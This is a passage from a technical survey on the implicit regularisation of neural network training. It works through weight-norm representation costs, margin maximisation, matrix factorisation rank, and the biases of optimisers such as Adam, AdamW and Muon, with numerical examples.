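All the targets in these experiments had the structure that the added layers favour, so the results are little evidence of how the layers affect learning on data without it. Another experiment complicates the explanation that the linear layers help because of their effect on the weight norm. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, with plain stochastic gradient descent, the layers still helped, although the weight norm hardly fell during training.

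They also tried adding ReLU layers instead of linear ones, with a target that varied along one direction. The deep ReLU networks predicted no better than the shallow ones and did not concentrate on the relevant direction. The benefit therefore came from the linear layers rather than from depth itself. Such layers occur in practice, for example in a transformer's attention layers, where the product of the query and key matrices acts as a linear layer.

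### Deep ReLU networks

The representation cost R_L has an explicit formula for networks with a single hidden layer, but nobody has one for deeper networks with ReLUs after every hidden layer. Ongie and Parhi do establish its general form for fully connected networks with unpenalised biases. Multiplying a function by α multiplies its cost by |α|^(2/L), because each of the L layers can take an equal share of the factor. The cost also satisfies R_L(f + g) ≤ R_L(f) + R_L(g), because two networks can run side by side and have their outputs added. These two properties make R_L^(L/2) a quasi-norm, which scales like an ordinary length but need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

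An example with two inputs and two outputs shows the failure. Let f have the outputs (max(0, x₁), 0) and g the outputs (0, max(0, x₂)). A chain of L weights equal to 1 computes either function, with a squared weight norm of 1 per layer. The average of f and g has the outputs ½max(0, x₁) and ½max(0, x₂). A lower bound by Ongie and Parhi, which uses the singular values of the function's derivatives, shows that this average needs a squared weight norm of 2^(1−2/L) per layer, which is 1 for two layers, 1.26 for three and 1.74 for ten.

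Under an ordinary norm, the average of two fits with equal norms is also a fit, and its norm is no larger than theirs. In a deep network, the average can require a larger weight norm than either fit, in which case a small weight norm favours one of the fits over their average. Ongie and Parhi prove this kind of failure for more than two layers when there are at least two inputs and two outputs. They leave open whether some true norm always stays within a constant factor of the quasi-norm. They also show that hidden layers of n² units are wide enough to reach the minimum for n examples.

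Deeper networks can also represent more functions with a finite weight norm. Any function that has a finite norm at one depth has one at the next, and going from two layers to three adds new functions, such as the pyramid. Three layers can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of up to eleven inputs. It is unknown whether each further layer adds more functions with a finite norm.

As the depth grows without limit, the cost again comes to resemble a rank. For piecewise linear functions, Jacot, whose result Ongie and Parhi restate, proved that the limit lies between two kinds of rank. The lower bound is the Jacobian rank, the largest number of independent directions in which the outputs respond to small changes at any one input. The upper bound is the bottleneck rank, the smallest k for which one can compress the input to k numbers and compute the output from those. The upper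 bound is easy to explain, at least on a bounded region. A few layers compute the k numbers, a few more compute the output, and the layers in between only have to pass the k numbers along, using k weights of size 1. In a very deep network these middle layers dominate the average, so it approaches k. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

For a function with a single output, both ranks are at most 1 because the output is a one-number bottleneck. In the limit of infinite depth, every non-constant function of this kind has a cost of 1, no matter how many input directions it uses, whereas with added linear layers the cost depends on the function's index rank. This agrees with the experiment in which deep ReLU networks failed to find the relevant direction, though those networks were far from infinitely deep.

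At ordinary depths, the norm still limits how much a function bends. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) measure the average density of creases near the data after small random changes to the biases. They show that the representation cost gives an upper bound on this density.

### Description length and circuit size

Weight decay would be a form of Occam's razor if the functions with a small weight norm were exactly those with a short description. For networks with one hidden layer, one direction holds approximately, since a small norm implies a short approximate description. To see this, take a network that computes f and rescale each unit so that its incoming weights have length 1 and f is unchanged. Let aₖ be the outgoing weight of unit k after rescaling, and let A be the sum of the |aₖ|, which is small if the weight norm is small.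 Now draw m units at random, unit k with probability |aₖ|/A, and give each drawn unit the outgoing weight A/m with the sign of aₖ. On average the new network computes f. Its typical error on an input is at most AB/√m, where B is the largest value that any unit takes there. An error of ε therefore requires at most about (AB/ε)² units, however many the original network had. Listing the weights of these units to limited precision gives an approximate description of f, and a smaller A makes the list shorter.

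A function that needs few units can still have a high cost, because the cost also measures steepness. The function 1,000,000·max(0, x) needs only one unit, but with two layers its cost is a million. Depth reduces this effect, because the cost grows as the slope to the power 2/L, where L is the number of layers. With twelve layers, the same function has a cost of only 10.

Minimising the weight norm can also favour a more complicated function over a short rule. The parity of d inputs, each +1 or −1, is their product, which depends only on their sum. Parkinson and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network that uses only the sum needs a squared weight norm of order d^(3/2), while other networks fit all the same examples with one of order d, so for large d the minimum-norm solution doesn't use only the sum. But with enough added linear layers, the minimum-norm fit varies almost entirely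 along one direction.

In deep networks one can compare the norm with the size of a logical circuit. A NAND gate returns 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise, and one can build any logical circuit from such gates. For inputs of 0 and 1,

NAND(x, y) = 1 − max(0, x + y − 1),

which takes three weights of size 1 if biases are free. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running list of values that skip connections carry forward. If these connections are free as well and the list is long enough, a circuit of s gates needs a total squared norm of at most 3s, apart from the weights that read in the inputs and read out the answer.

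In a plain network of the same depth, carrying a value forward adds 1 to the squared norm for every layer the value passes through before a gate uses it. In this construction, a small circuit that needs its early results again much later therefore has a small norm in a residual network but can have a far larger one in a plain network. The bound guarantees that functions with small circuits have small norms, but it does not guarantee the converse.

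## Does gradient descent minimise the weight norm at all?

Without weight decay, gradient descent may or may not end at a function with a small representation cost. It comes closest to doing so in classification, where the weights grow without limit.

### Classification and the rising margin

For training example i, let qᵢ = yᵢf(w, xᵢ), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. In a homogeneous network with L layers, doubling the weights multiplies every qᵢ by 2^L. To compare directions of w fairly, we therefore divide the smallest qᵢ by ‖w‖^L, which gives the normalised margin. Maximising this margin is equivalent to finding the smallest-norm weights with qᵢ ≥ 1 for all i.

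Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow keeps raising a smoothed version of this margin once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Let S = Σ exp(−qᵢ) be the total exponential loss. The smoothed margin is log(1/S)/‖w‖^L, and it approaches the normalised margin as the weights grow. Homogeneity implies ⟨∇qᵢ, w⟩ = L·qᵢ, and therefore

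½ d‖w‖²/dt = L·Σ qᵢ·exp(−qᵢ) ≥ L·S·log(1/S),

because no single term exp(−qᵢ) exceeds S, so every qᵢ is at least log(1/S). The loss falls at the rate ‖∇S‖², which is at least the squared speed of the weights along their own direction. Combining the two facts gives

−dS/dt ≥ L·S·log(1/S) · d(log‖w‖)/dt.

Dividing by S·log(1/S) turns the left side into the rate of change of log log(1/S). So log(1/S) grows by at least as large a factor as ‖w‖^L. The ratio log(1/S)/‖w‖^L therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the weights change direction as well as length.

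*Flavors of Margin* (2024) points out that knowing the margin rises doesn't tell us where it stops. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights can only settle at a stationary point of the problem of minimising ‖w‖² subject to qᵢ ≥ 1. Gunasekar and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for linear networks, but had to assume that the direction converges. That assumption can fail, since Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled this out for networks made of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, by proving that the path of w/‖w‖ has finite length. Biases and skip connections break homogeneity, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But in an experiment on CIFAR-10, the margins also settled in a DenseNet, an image network that has both.

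### Stationary points with a large norm

A stationary point can need far larger weights than the minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU units and no biases. The training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose one unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the other starts active on neither. The inactive unit has zero gradient, so its weights never change. The active unit's incoming weight vector turns until it points along (0, 1), halfway between the inputs. To reach a margin of 1, this unit needs incoming weights (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2, which gives a squared norm of 8.

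With one unit pointing at each input, a squared norm of about 3.9 is enough. The two solutions also differ on new data. For the input (1, 0), the network with one working unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 0.94. If the training inputs are instead (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the squared norm is 200 with one working unit and 4 with two.

The larger solution is stationary in parameter space but not in function space, because the unused unit contributes only through a product of weights that are all zero in the limit direction. The same reasoning applies to β = (1, 0) in the two-layer diagonal network.

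This outcome has a positive probability under standard random initialisation. With only two units whose weights point in random directions, it works out at about 0.6%. For other networks, Vardi and colleagues determined what one can guarantee about the limit of gradient flow once it classifies the training data correctly:

| Network | Guarantee for the limit direction |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Smallest weight norm |
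| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | Smallest weight norm, if no hidden unit ends with zero incoming weights |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Local minimum, if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example |
| Two-layer convolutional | Stationary point only |
| Diagonal, three or more layers | Stationary point only |

In the simple example in the last row, the input is (1, 1) with label +1, and all weights of a three-layer diagonal network start at 1. By symmetry the two coefficients stay equal, so the limit is proportional to (½, ½). That function needs a squared norm of 3.78, while (1, 0) needs only 3. Most of these counterexamples depend on chosen starting weights, and Vardi and colleagues did not work out how often random starting weights also fail to reach the smallest norm. They also proved a weaker positive result for linear networks of any depth: each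 layer has the smallest norm possible given the other layers, so reducing the norm further requires changing at least two layers at once.

### How slowly the limit arrives

Even when the limit direction has the smallest norm, ordinary training may end long before reaching it. Lyu and Li showed that the weight norm grows only like (log t)^(1/L). By the definition of the smoothed margin, doubling the weight norm while the margin stays the same multiplies log(1/S) by 2^L. A five-layer network with a loss of 0.01 would therefore have to reach a loss of 10⁻⁶⁴ before its weight norm doubled. Weights that don't move, such as those of the inactive ReLU unit, become a smaller share of w only through this growth.

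Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. So even after a very long run by normal standards, constant-step training left the margin well below an attainable value. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that in diagonal networks, the scale of the initial weights and the accuracy of the final fit jointly determine whether the preference predicted for infinite training appears. A correct theorem about infinite training can therefore be a poor description of a network trained for a finite time.

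### Squared loss and deep diagonal networks

With squared loss, the weights usually converge to finite values instead of growing endlessly, so the starting point can still affect where they end up. In the plain linear model, gradient descent ends at the interpolating weights nearest to where it began. Woodworth and colleagues found that this isn't true of the two-layer diagonal network. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and target 2, gradient flow from initial weights of 0.1 led to a first coefficient of 0.097, but the nearest interpolating weights give 0.028. With initial weights of 0.01, the two values are 0.010 and 0.0003. Both approach zero as the initial weights shrink, so at depth two, minimising the weight norm still gives the correct limit.

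With three layers it fails in the limit too. Let β = w₊³ − w₋³ in each coordinate, start all weights at α, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficient. Gradient flow gives ẇ₊ = −3g·w₊², so 1/w₊ changes at the rate 3g, and 1/w₋ at the rate −3g. Write z for −3α times the integral of g over training. Then w₊ = α/(1 − z) and w₋ = α/(1 + z), and

β = α³ · [(1 − z)⁻³ − (1 + z)⁻³].

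The gradient of the loss is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the values of z for all coordinates together form a vector Xᵀν. If α is tiny, the factor α³ makes a coefficient negligible unless its z is very close to 1 or −1. In the limit, z equals 1 where β is positive, equals −1 where β is negative, and lies between the two where β is zero. Any other interpolating solution β′ then satisfies

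Σ|β′ᵢ| ≥ ⟨z, β′⟩ = ⟨z, β⟩ = Σ|βᵢ|,

where the middle step holds because both solutions give the same outputs on the training inputs. Gradient flow therefore ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for every depth D ≥ 3, provided that training reaches an exact fit. Minimising the weight norm would instead minimise the ℓ_(2/D) quantity.

The two criteria can select different functions. Take the training inputs (0, 1, −1) and (1, 2.1, 0), with targets 0 and 2.1. The first example requires β₂ = β₃, and the second requires β₁ + 2.1β₂ = 2.1. Among the solutions, (0, 1, 1) has a smaller ℓ1 norm than (2.1, 0, 0), at 2 compared with 2.1. In a three-layer diagonal network, however, representing (0, 1, 1) takes a squared weight norm of at least 6, while representing (2.1, 0, 0) takes only 3·2.1^(2/3) ≈ 4.92.

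| How one selects the solution | β | Smallest squared weight norm for this β |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, α = 1 | (0.65, 0.69, 0.69) | 6.94 |
| Gradient flow, α = 0.1 | (0.31, 0.85, 0.85) | 6.77 |
| Gradient flow, α = 0.01 | (0.005, 0.997, 0.997) | 6.08 |
| Gradient flow, limit of small α | (0, 1, 1) | 6 |
| Smallest weight norm | (2.1, 0, 0) | 4.92 |

Gradient flow finds a solution that uses the second and third inputs, while the minimum-norm solution uses the first, although both fit the data exactly. A very weak weight-decay penalty would make (2.1, 0, 0) the best solution of the training objective. Explicit and implicit regularisation therefore favour different solutions in this network, even for arbitrarily small initial weights.

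Depth does change how small the initialisation must be for the limit to appear. In the three-layer network with α = 0.01, the product of the weights along a path starts at 10⁻⁶, and the first coefficient ends at 0.005. In a two-layer diagonal network whose products also start at 10⁻⁶, the first coefficient ends at about 0.42. Woodworth and colleagues prove that with three or more layers, α no longer has to be exponentially small for the result to come close to the ℓ1 solution.

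### Matrix factorisation: norm or rank?

The longest dispute over the weight norm concerns matrix factorisation, in which a linear network W = UVᵀ fills in the missing entries of a matrix. The representation cost of W is twice its nuclear norm. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) found that gradient descent from small weights ended at matrices with close to the minimum nuclear norm. They conjectured that the norm converges to the minimum as the initial weights and the step size approach zero, and proved this in a special case.

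Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, varied the number of known entries and also trained deeper factorisations. When few entries were known, gradient descent returned matrices with a lower rank but a higher nuclear norm than the matrix of minimum nuclear norm. They noticed a similar gap in the 2017 experiments. On their reading, gradient descent favours low rank, and it minimises the nuclear norm only when enough entries are known for the two criteria to select the same matrix. They conjectured that no norm or quasi-norm describes the preference in general.

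Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, supported this view with a 2 × 2 matrix. The known entries are W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and the network has to fill in W₁₁. The nuclear norm of a solution is √(W₁₁² + 4), so minimising it gives W₁₁ = 0. Every solution has rank two, because its determinant is −1. But as W₁₁ grows, the singular values approach W₁₁ and 1/W₁₁, so the matrix gets closer to rank one.

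Gradient flow often sends every norm of W to infinity while W approaches rank one. If the layers start out balanced, the determinant of W can't change sign during training. If the determinant starts positive, W₁₁·W₂₂ therefore stays larger than W₁₂·W₂₁. As the loss falls toward zero, W₁₂·W₂₁ approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so W₁₁ has to grow without limit. When W₂₂ reaches 0.01, W₁₁ is around 100 or more. Razin and Cohen proved that this divergence happens with probability at least one half for suitable random initial weights, at any depth from two layers up.

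This doesn't strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that training converges to a finite solution. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample to the conjecture and describes what gradient flow does instead. It studies the symmetric form W = UUᵀ. Near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is almost constant, so U grows exponentially along each of the gradient's eigenvectors, at a rate set by the eigenvalue. The component along the fastest-growing direction soon becomes much larger than the others, so W is close to rank one.

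In the simplest case all entries are known and the target matrix has eigenvalues μᵢ. If W starts at a small multiple α of the identity, its i-th eigenvalue at time t is

αμᵢ / (α + (μᵢ − α)·e^(−2μᵢt)).

This value stays near zero until about t = log(1/α)/(2μᵢ) and then rises quickly to μᵢ. With α = 10⁻⁶ and eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the two values rise at about t = 3.5 and t = 6.9. Between those times, the network computes a nearly perfect rank-one approximation of the target.

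Li, Luo and Lyu show that something similar happens when only some entries are known. Their algorithm, greedy low-rank learning, first lowers the loss using matrices of rank one. If it gets stuck above the minimum, it adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and continues with rank two, and so on until the fit is as good as possible. Under some assumptions, gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights follows the same path. With more layers, the initial weights don't have to be as small. The algorithm is a heuristic, so it need not find the lowest rank that fits. It describes the path training takes rather than a quantity that training minimises. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) still treats rank as a more useful summary than norms, and extends it to tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions.

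### ReLU networks with squared loss

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no function of the weights, whether a norm, a rank or something else, can describe the preference exactly, even for a single ReLU unit, max(0, ⟨w, x⟩). Their proof builds on a small data set with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and targets 16, 18 and 0, where γ is positive. The first two examples force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third only requires w₂ + w₃ to be zero or negative. The solution with the smallest norm is (5, −1, 0).

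Starting from zero, gradient flow first raises w₂. This makes the unit active on the third example, whose target is 0, and the resulting error pushes w₃ below zero. Later w₂ falls, the unit becomes inactive on the third example, and w₃ stops changing. Its final value is about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

Changing γ does not change which weights fit the data. If gradient flow always minimised some function of the weights among the solutions, that function would have to be minimal, and therefore equal, at all three endpoints. Vardi and Shamir extend this reasoning to show that the function would have to be constant over all nonzero weights, so minimising it would not distinguish one solution from another. If the unit also has a trainable outgoing weight, such a function can depend only on the balance between incoming and outgoing weights, which gradient flow conserves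 anyway.

The theorem rules out an exact description that does not depend on the data, but Vardi and Shamir give an approximate one. They show that if gradient flow from zero converges to an exact fit, the weight norm of a single ReLU unit is at most twice the minimum. They also show that the difficulty comes from the flat part of the ReLU. With a strictly increasing activation function, a single unit that reaches an exact fit always ends at the interpolating weights nearest to the start.

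*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that once the set of examples on which a single ReLU is active stops changing, gradient descent on it is identical to gradient descent on a linear model trained on those examples alone. From then on, the argument for linear models applies, but with the weights at that moment as the starting point. In the example above, w₃ had already moved away from zero by then.

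For networks with many hidden units, the most detailed results concern orthogonal training inputs, which allow an exact analysis. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network without biases fits n orthogonal inputs of length 1, half with target +1 and half with target −1. A unit that fits k examples with the same target contributes 2√k to the squared norm. The network with the smallest norm therefore uses one unit for all the positive examples and one for all the negative ones. For n = 64, its squared norm is about 23, compared with 128 for a network with a separate unit for each example.

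Gradient flow can find the minimum-norm network only if some unit starts out active on all the positive examples, and another on all the negative ones. A randomly initialised unit is active on a given set of n/2 examples with probability 2^(−n/2), so such units are likely to exist only if the width is exponential in n. Boursier and others had already shown that exponentially wide networks reach the minimum norm and that, with high probability, much narrower ones do not. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) showed that if the width is at least of order log n, the squared norm is still of order √n, which is within a constant factor of the minimum.

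Their proof shows that, from very small initial weights, the loss stays on a plateau until one unit suddenly grows and fits all the unfitted examples on which it is active. That unit then stops changing, and the next plateau begins. A rough calculation shows why the norm stays moderate. If each new unit fits half of the remaining examples whose targets share its sign, the 32 positive examples fall into groups of 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The negative examples split the same way, so the total squared norm is about 49, roughly twice the minimum and well below 128.

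These networks grow one unit at a time, much as a matrix factorisation gains one rank at a time. Orthogonal inputs and vanishing initial weights are strong restrictions, though. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) studies rank in ReLU networks and reports positive results for deep ones. No comparable theorem establishes how close ordinary deep networks come to the minimum norm on natural data.

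### What remains of the claim

As a formula, "the smallest weight norm, translated into functions by F" is wrong for some architectures trained with squared loss, and the errors can be large. But F still produces each of the exceptions. In the three-layer diagonal network, a weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a coefficient starts to grow rapidly when its accumulated gradient passes a threshold, regardless of its final size. In the 2 × 2 example, the missing entry, W₁₁, diverges to infinity because W is a product of matrices. A model that adjusted the four entries directly would have left W₁₁ at its starting value. The single ReLU unit's weight is displaced because the activation function has a flat part. Razin and Cohen make the general point that implicit regularisation comes from the optimiser and the model together, not from the optimiser alone.

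The architecture therefore still shapes the outcome, but through the metric that F induces along the whole path and not only through the representation cost of the endpoint. This claim is weaker because it is harder to use for prediction. One can compute a representation cost from the architecture before seeing any data, whereas the path also depends on the data, the loss and the initial weights. In classification, for example, Lyu and Li show that the limit direction is the maximum-margin solution of a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at that limit. This result is exact, but one has to train the network to know those features.

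## How much of the bias comes from the optimiser instead?

Gerbelot and colleagues rank the architecture above the optimiser, but they base this ranking mostly on models trained by gradient descent. One can make the opposite comparison in a fixed linear model by keeping the map F the same and changing only the optimiser.

Steepest descent is a family of optimisers that differ in how they measure the length of a step. Given a norm ‖·‖, each step moves along the v that minimises ⟨∇L(w), v⟩ + ½‖v‖². The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent, and the ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the entries of v, gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss.

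In the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the single example (2, 1) and answer 5, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1). So each optimiser moves in a straight line from zero weights until it fits the example.

| Optimiser | Learned weights | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Output on the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1 |
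| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With one training example, each optimiser finds the fit that is smallest in its own norm. With several examples and squared loss, this is guaranteed only for gradient descent and steepest descent in other quadratic norms. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on two examples. The solution depended on the step size, and even very small steps didn't lead to the minimum-norm fit. Coordinate descent can also miss the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, so its preference for that fit is only approximate.

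For classification the result is exact. Let the data be separable, let L be the sum of exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩), and let γ be the largest margin that any w with ‖w‖ = 1 achieves. Write ‖g‖⁎ for the largest value of ⟨g, v⟩ over all v of norm 1. The inner product of −∇L with the best separator is at least γL, so ‖∇L‖⁎ ≥ γL. With very small steps, the weights move at speed ‖∇L‖⁎ and the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖⁎². Therefore

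d log(1/L)/dt = ‖∇L‖⁎²/L ≥ γ·‖∇L‖⁎,

and log(1/L) grows at least γ times as fast as ‖w‖. Every yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is at least log(1/L), so the margin divided by ‖w‖ approaches γ. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues proved this for any norm and any starting point, provided the steps are small enough.

The choice of norm affects how the classifier responds to changes in its input. Changing an input by δ changes the output by at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖⁎, where ‖·‖⁎ is the dual norm, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) concludes that coordinate descent gives the linear classifier most robust to small changes in every input coordinate at once, while sign descent gives the one most robust to changes whose total size across coordinates is small.

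### Adam and AdamW

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient g and v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,  w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε).

If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so m/√v is close to the sign of g. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin in a linear classifier. Their proof assumes that ε is zero, that each gradient is computed from all the examples, and that the learning rate η shrinks to zero slowly enough for its sum to diverge. For many such schedules, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks polynomially in the number of steps t, much faster than the 1/log t rate of gradient descent. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest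 Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended the result to several classes, where the relevant norm is the largest absolute entry of the weight matrix.

If ε is positive, it eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update as the gradients shrink. Adam then acts like gradient descent and favours the ℓ2 margin. *Flavors of Margin* reports both phases in a network trained to tell two MNIST digits apart. Adam first raised the ℓ∞ margin and began to favour the ℓ2 margin only when the loss was below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing. The ℓ∞ result therefore describes an ordinary run better, even though Adam favours the ℓ2 margin in the limit.

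AdamW, a common variant, also subtracts ηλw from the weights at each step without dividing that term by √v. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, the ratio m/√v has magnitude about 1, and the weight stops moving when λ|w| reaches 1. Xie and Li, in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), proved that AdamW can converge only to stationary points of the loss subject to an upper limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. So AdamW's weight decay limits the size of the largest weight, whereas the representation costs derived so far assume a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

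### Muon

Muon, a recent optimiser for language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Without momentum, its idealised form keeps the singular directions of the gradient matrix and sets all the positive singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent maximises the margin defined by that norm in linear classifiers.

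Computing singular values exactly is slow, so the usual implementation divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is its length and ε is 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ to the singular values five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version instead reaches the ordinary ℓ2 margin on separable data in a linear model, if the step size is small enough. Once ‖G‖ is far below ε, the singular values entering the polynomial are so small that only its linear term matters. Five rounds multiply them by 3.4445⁵, or about 485, so the update is nearly 485·G/ε, an ordinary gradient step. The remaining errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path.

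For a single positive example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, maximising the ℓ2 margin gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while maximising the spectral margin gives equal weights. Removing ε does not by itself restore the spectral solution. With a simpler cubic polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, the ratio is still 1.57 after one round and 1.22 after two. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by letting the number of rounds grow logarithmically during training. As with Adam, the ℓ2 limit appears only when gradients are extremely small, so it may have little bearing on a language model whose training stops well before that.

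### Networks with several layers

*Flavors of Margin* extends Lyu and Li's theorem on homogeneous networks from gradient descent to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. The optimiser's norm replaces the ℓ2 norm both in the margin that rises during training and in the optimisation problem whose stationary points are the possible limits.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, add momentum. They prove that Adam with ε = 0 favours the ℓ∞ margin, and that Muon with exact singular values favours the margin measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer. Their proofs require stronger conditions. The network must be smooth in its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLUs. The direction of the weights must also converge to one with a positive margin, and the learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L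 − 1) in a network with L layers. They also trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. With both ReLU and squared ReLU activations, gradient descent achieved the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest ℓ∞ margins.

The condition on the learning rate matters a great deal. In *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), they consider learning rates proportional to t^α. Adam's average v can shrink by no more than a factor of β₂ per step. If α is above 1/L − ½, the squared gradients shrink faster than this, and v continues to reflect the large gradients from early in training. The relative step sizes of the weights then freeze, and Adam ends up favouring a margin in the norm

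√(Σⱼ √ωⱼ·wⱼ²),

where ωⱼ is larger for weights that received large gradients early on. Different initial weights lead to different ωⱼ. Gronich and Vardi prove that for deep linear networks no convex function of the weights, except a constant, can describe the preference across all runs.

With a constant learning rate (α = 0), Adam's bias therefore depends on depth. With one or two layers, Adam favours the ℓ∞ margin, provided the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries. With three or more, the margin it favours depends on the run. The learning-rate schedule changes the norm here, although Gerbelot and colleagues put step size in the least important group of choices. In three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST images, the ℓ∞ margin was largest when the learning rate fell like t^(−0.7) and smallest when it was constant or nearly so, as predicted. The order was the same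 with the default ε.

Differences between final margins may still have little effect on prediction. *Flavors of Margin* describes an experiment in which a network with few nonzero weights labelled random inputs and wider networks learned to predict its labels. Coordinate descent, which favours few nonzero weights, produced more networks with high test accuracy than gradient descent. But switching from gradient to coordinate descent once the training accuracy was perfect helped only slightly. Most of the advantage therefore had to come from before that point, a period the margin theorems do not cover.

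### Changing the architecture and the norm together

We can repeat the worked example for linear networks, x = (1, 2) with target 2, using each of the three norms. Each network has two layers. The entries are the coefficients β of the exact fit that needs the smallest weights in each norm.

| Network | Smallest ℓ1 norm of the weights | Smallest ℓ2 norm | Smallest ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.67, 0.67) |
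| Diagonal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Convolutional | (0, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) |

The architecture affects the result only in the ℓ2 column. In the ℓ∞ column, no weight may exceed M, so the output on (1, 2) is largest when every weight equals M, which makes the two coefficients equal in all three networks.

Part of this pattern holds for all linear functions. The smallest possible ℓ∞ norm is the square root of the largest |βⱼ| in a diagonal network, and that number divided by √r in a fully connected network with r hidden units. Ranking linear functions by this minimum therefore gives the same order for both networks. The order differs between the networks for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, although this example doesn't show the difference for ℓ1. The minimum ℓ1 norm is 2√(Σⱼ|βⱼ|) for the fully connected network and 2Σⱼ√|βⱼ| for the diagonal one, which favours sparse functions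 more strongly.

These are minimum-norm solutions, whereas the theorems for networks guarantee only stationary points. Even so, the table shows that the claim that architecture matters more than the optimiser cannot hold for every pair of architectures and every optimiser.

Gerbelot and colleagues' evidence for their ranking is narrower. They fill in a matrix whose true rank is two by running gradient descent either on the entries of the matrix X or on the factors of X = UVᵀ. Small variations in gradient descent changed the solution, but replacing X by UVᵀ changed it more. This supports ranking the parametrisation above the details of gradient descent, but the experiment doesn't compare the parametrisation with a change of norm.

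### Why the two sources cannot be fully separated

Suppose an optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each small step, so that ẇ = −P·Jᵀ∇L(β). The coefficients then follow

β̇ = −J P Jᵀ ∇L(β).

J comes from the architecture and P from the optimiser, but the function depends only on the product JPJᵀ, and different pairs of J and P can give the same product.

The simplest case is one coefficient, β = w² with w > 0. Here J = 2w. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to β. Gradient descent on w gives ẇ = −2wg, and therefore

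β̇ = 2w·ẇ = −4w²g = −4βg.

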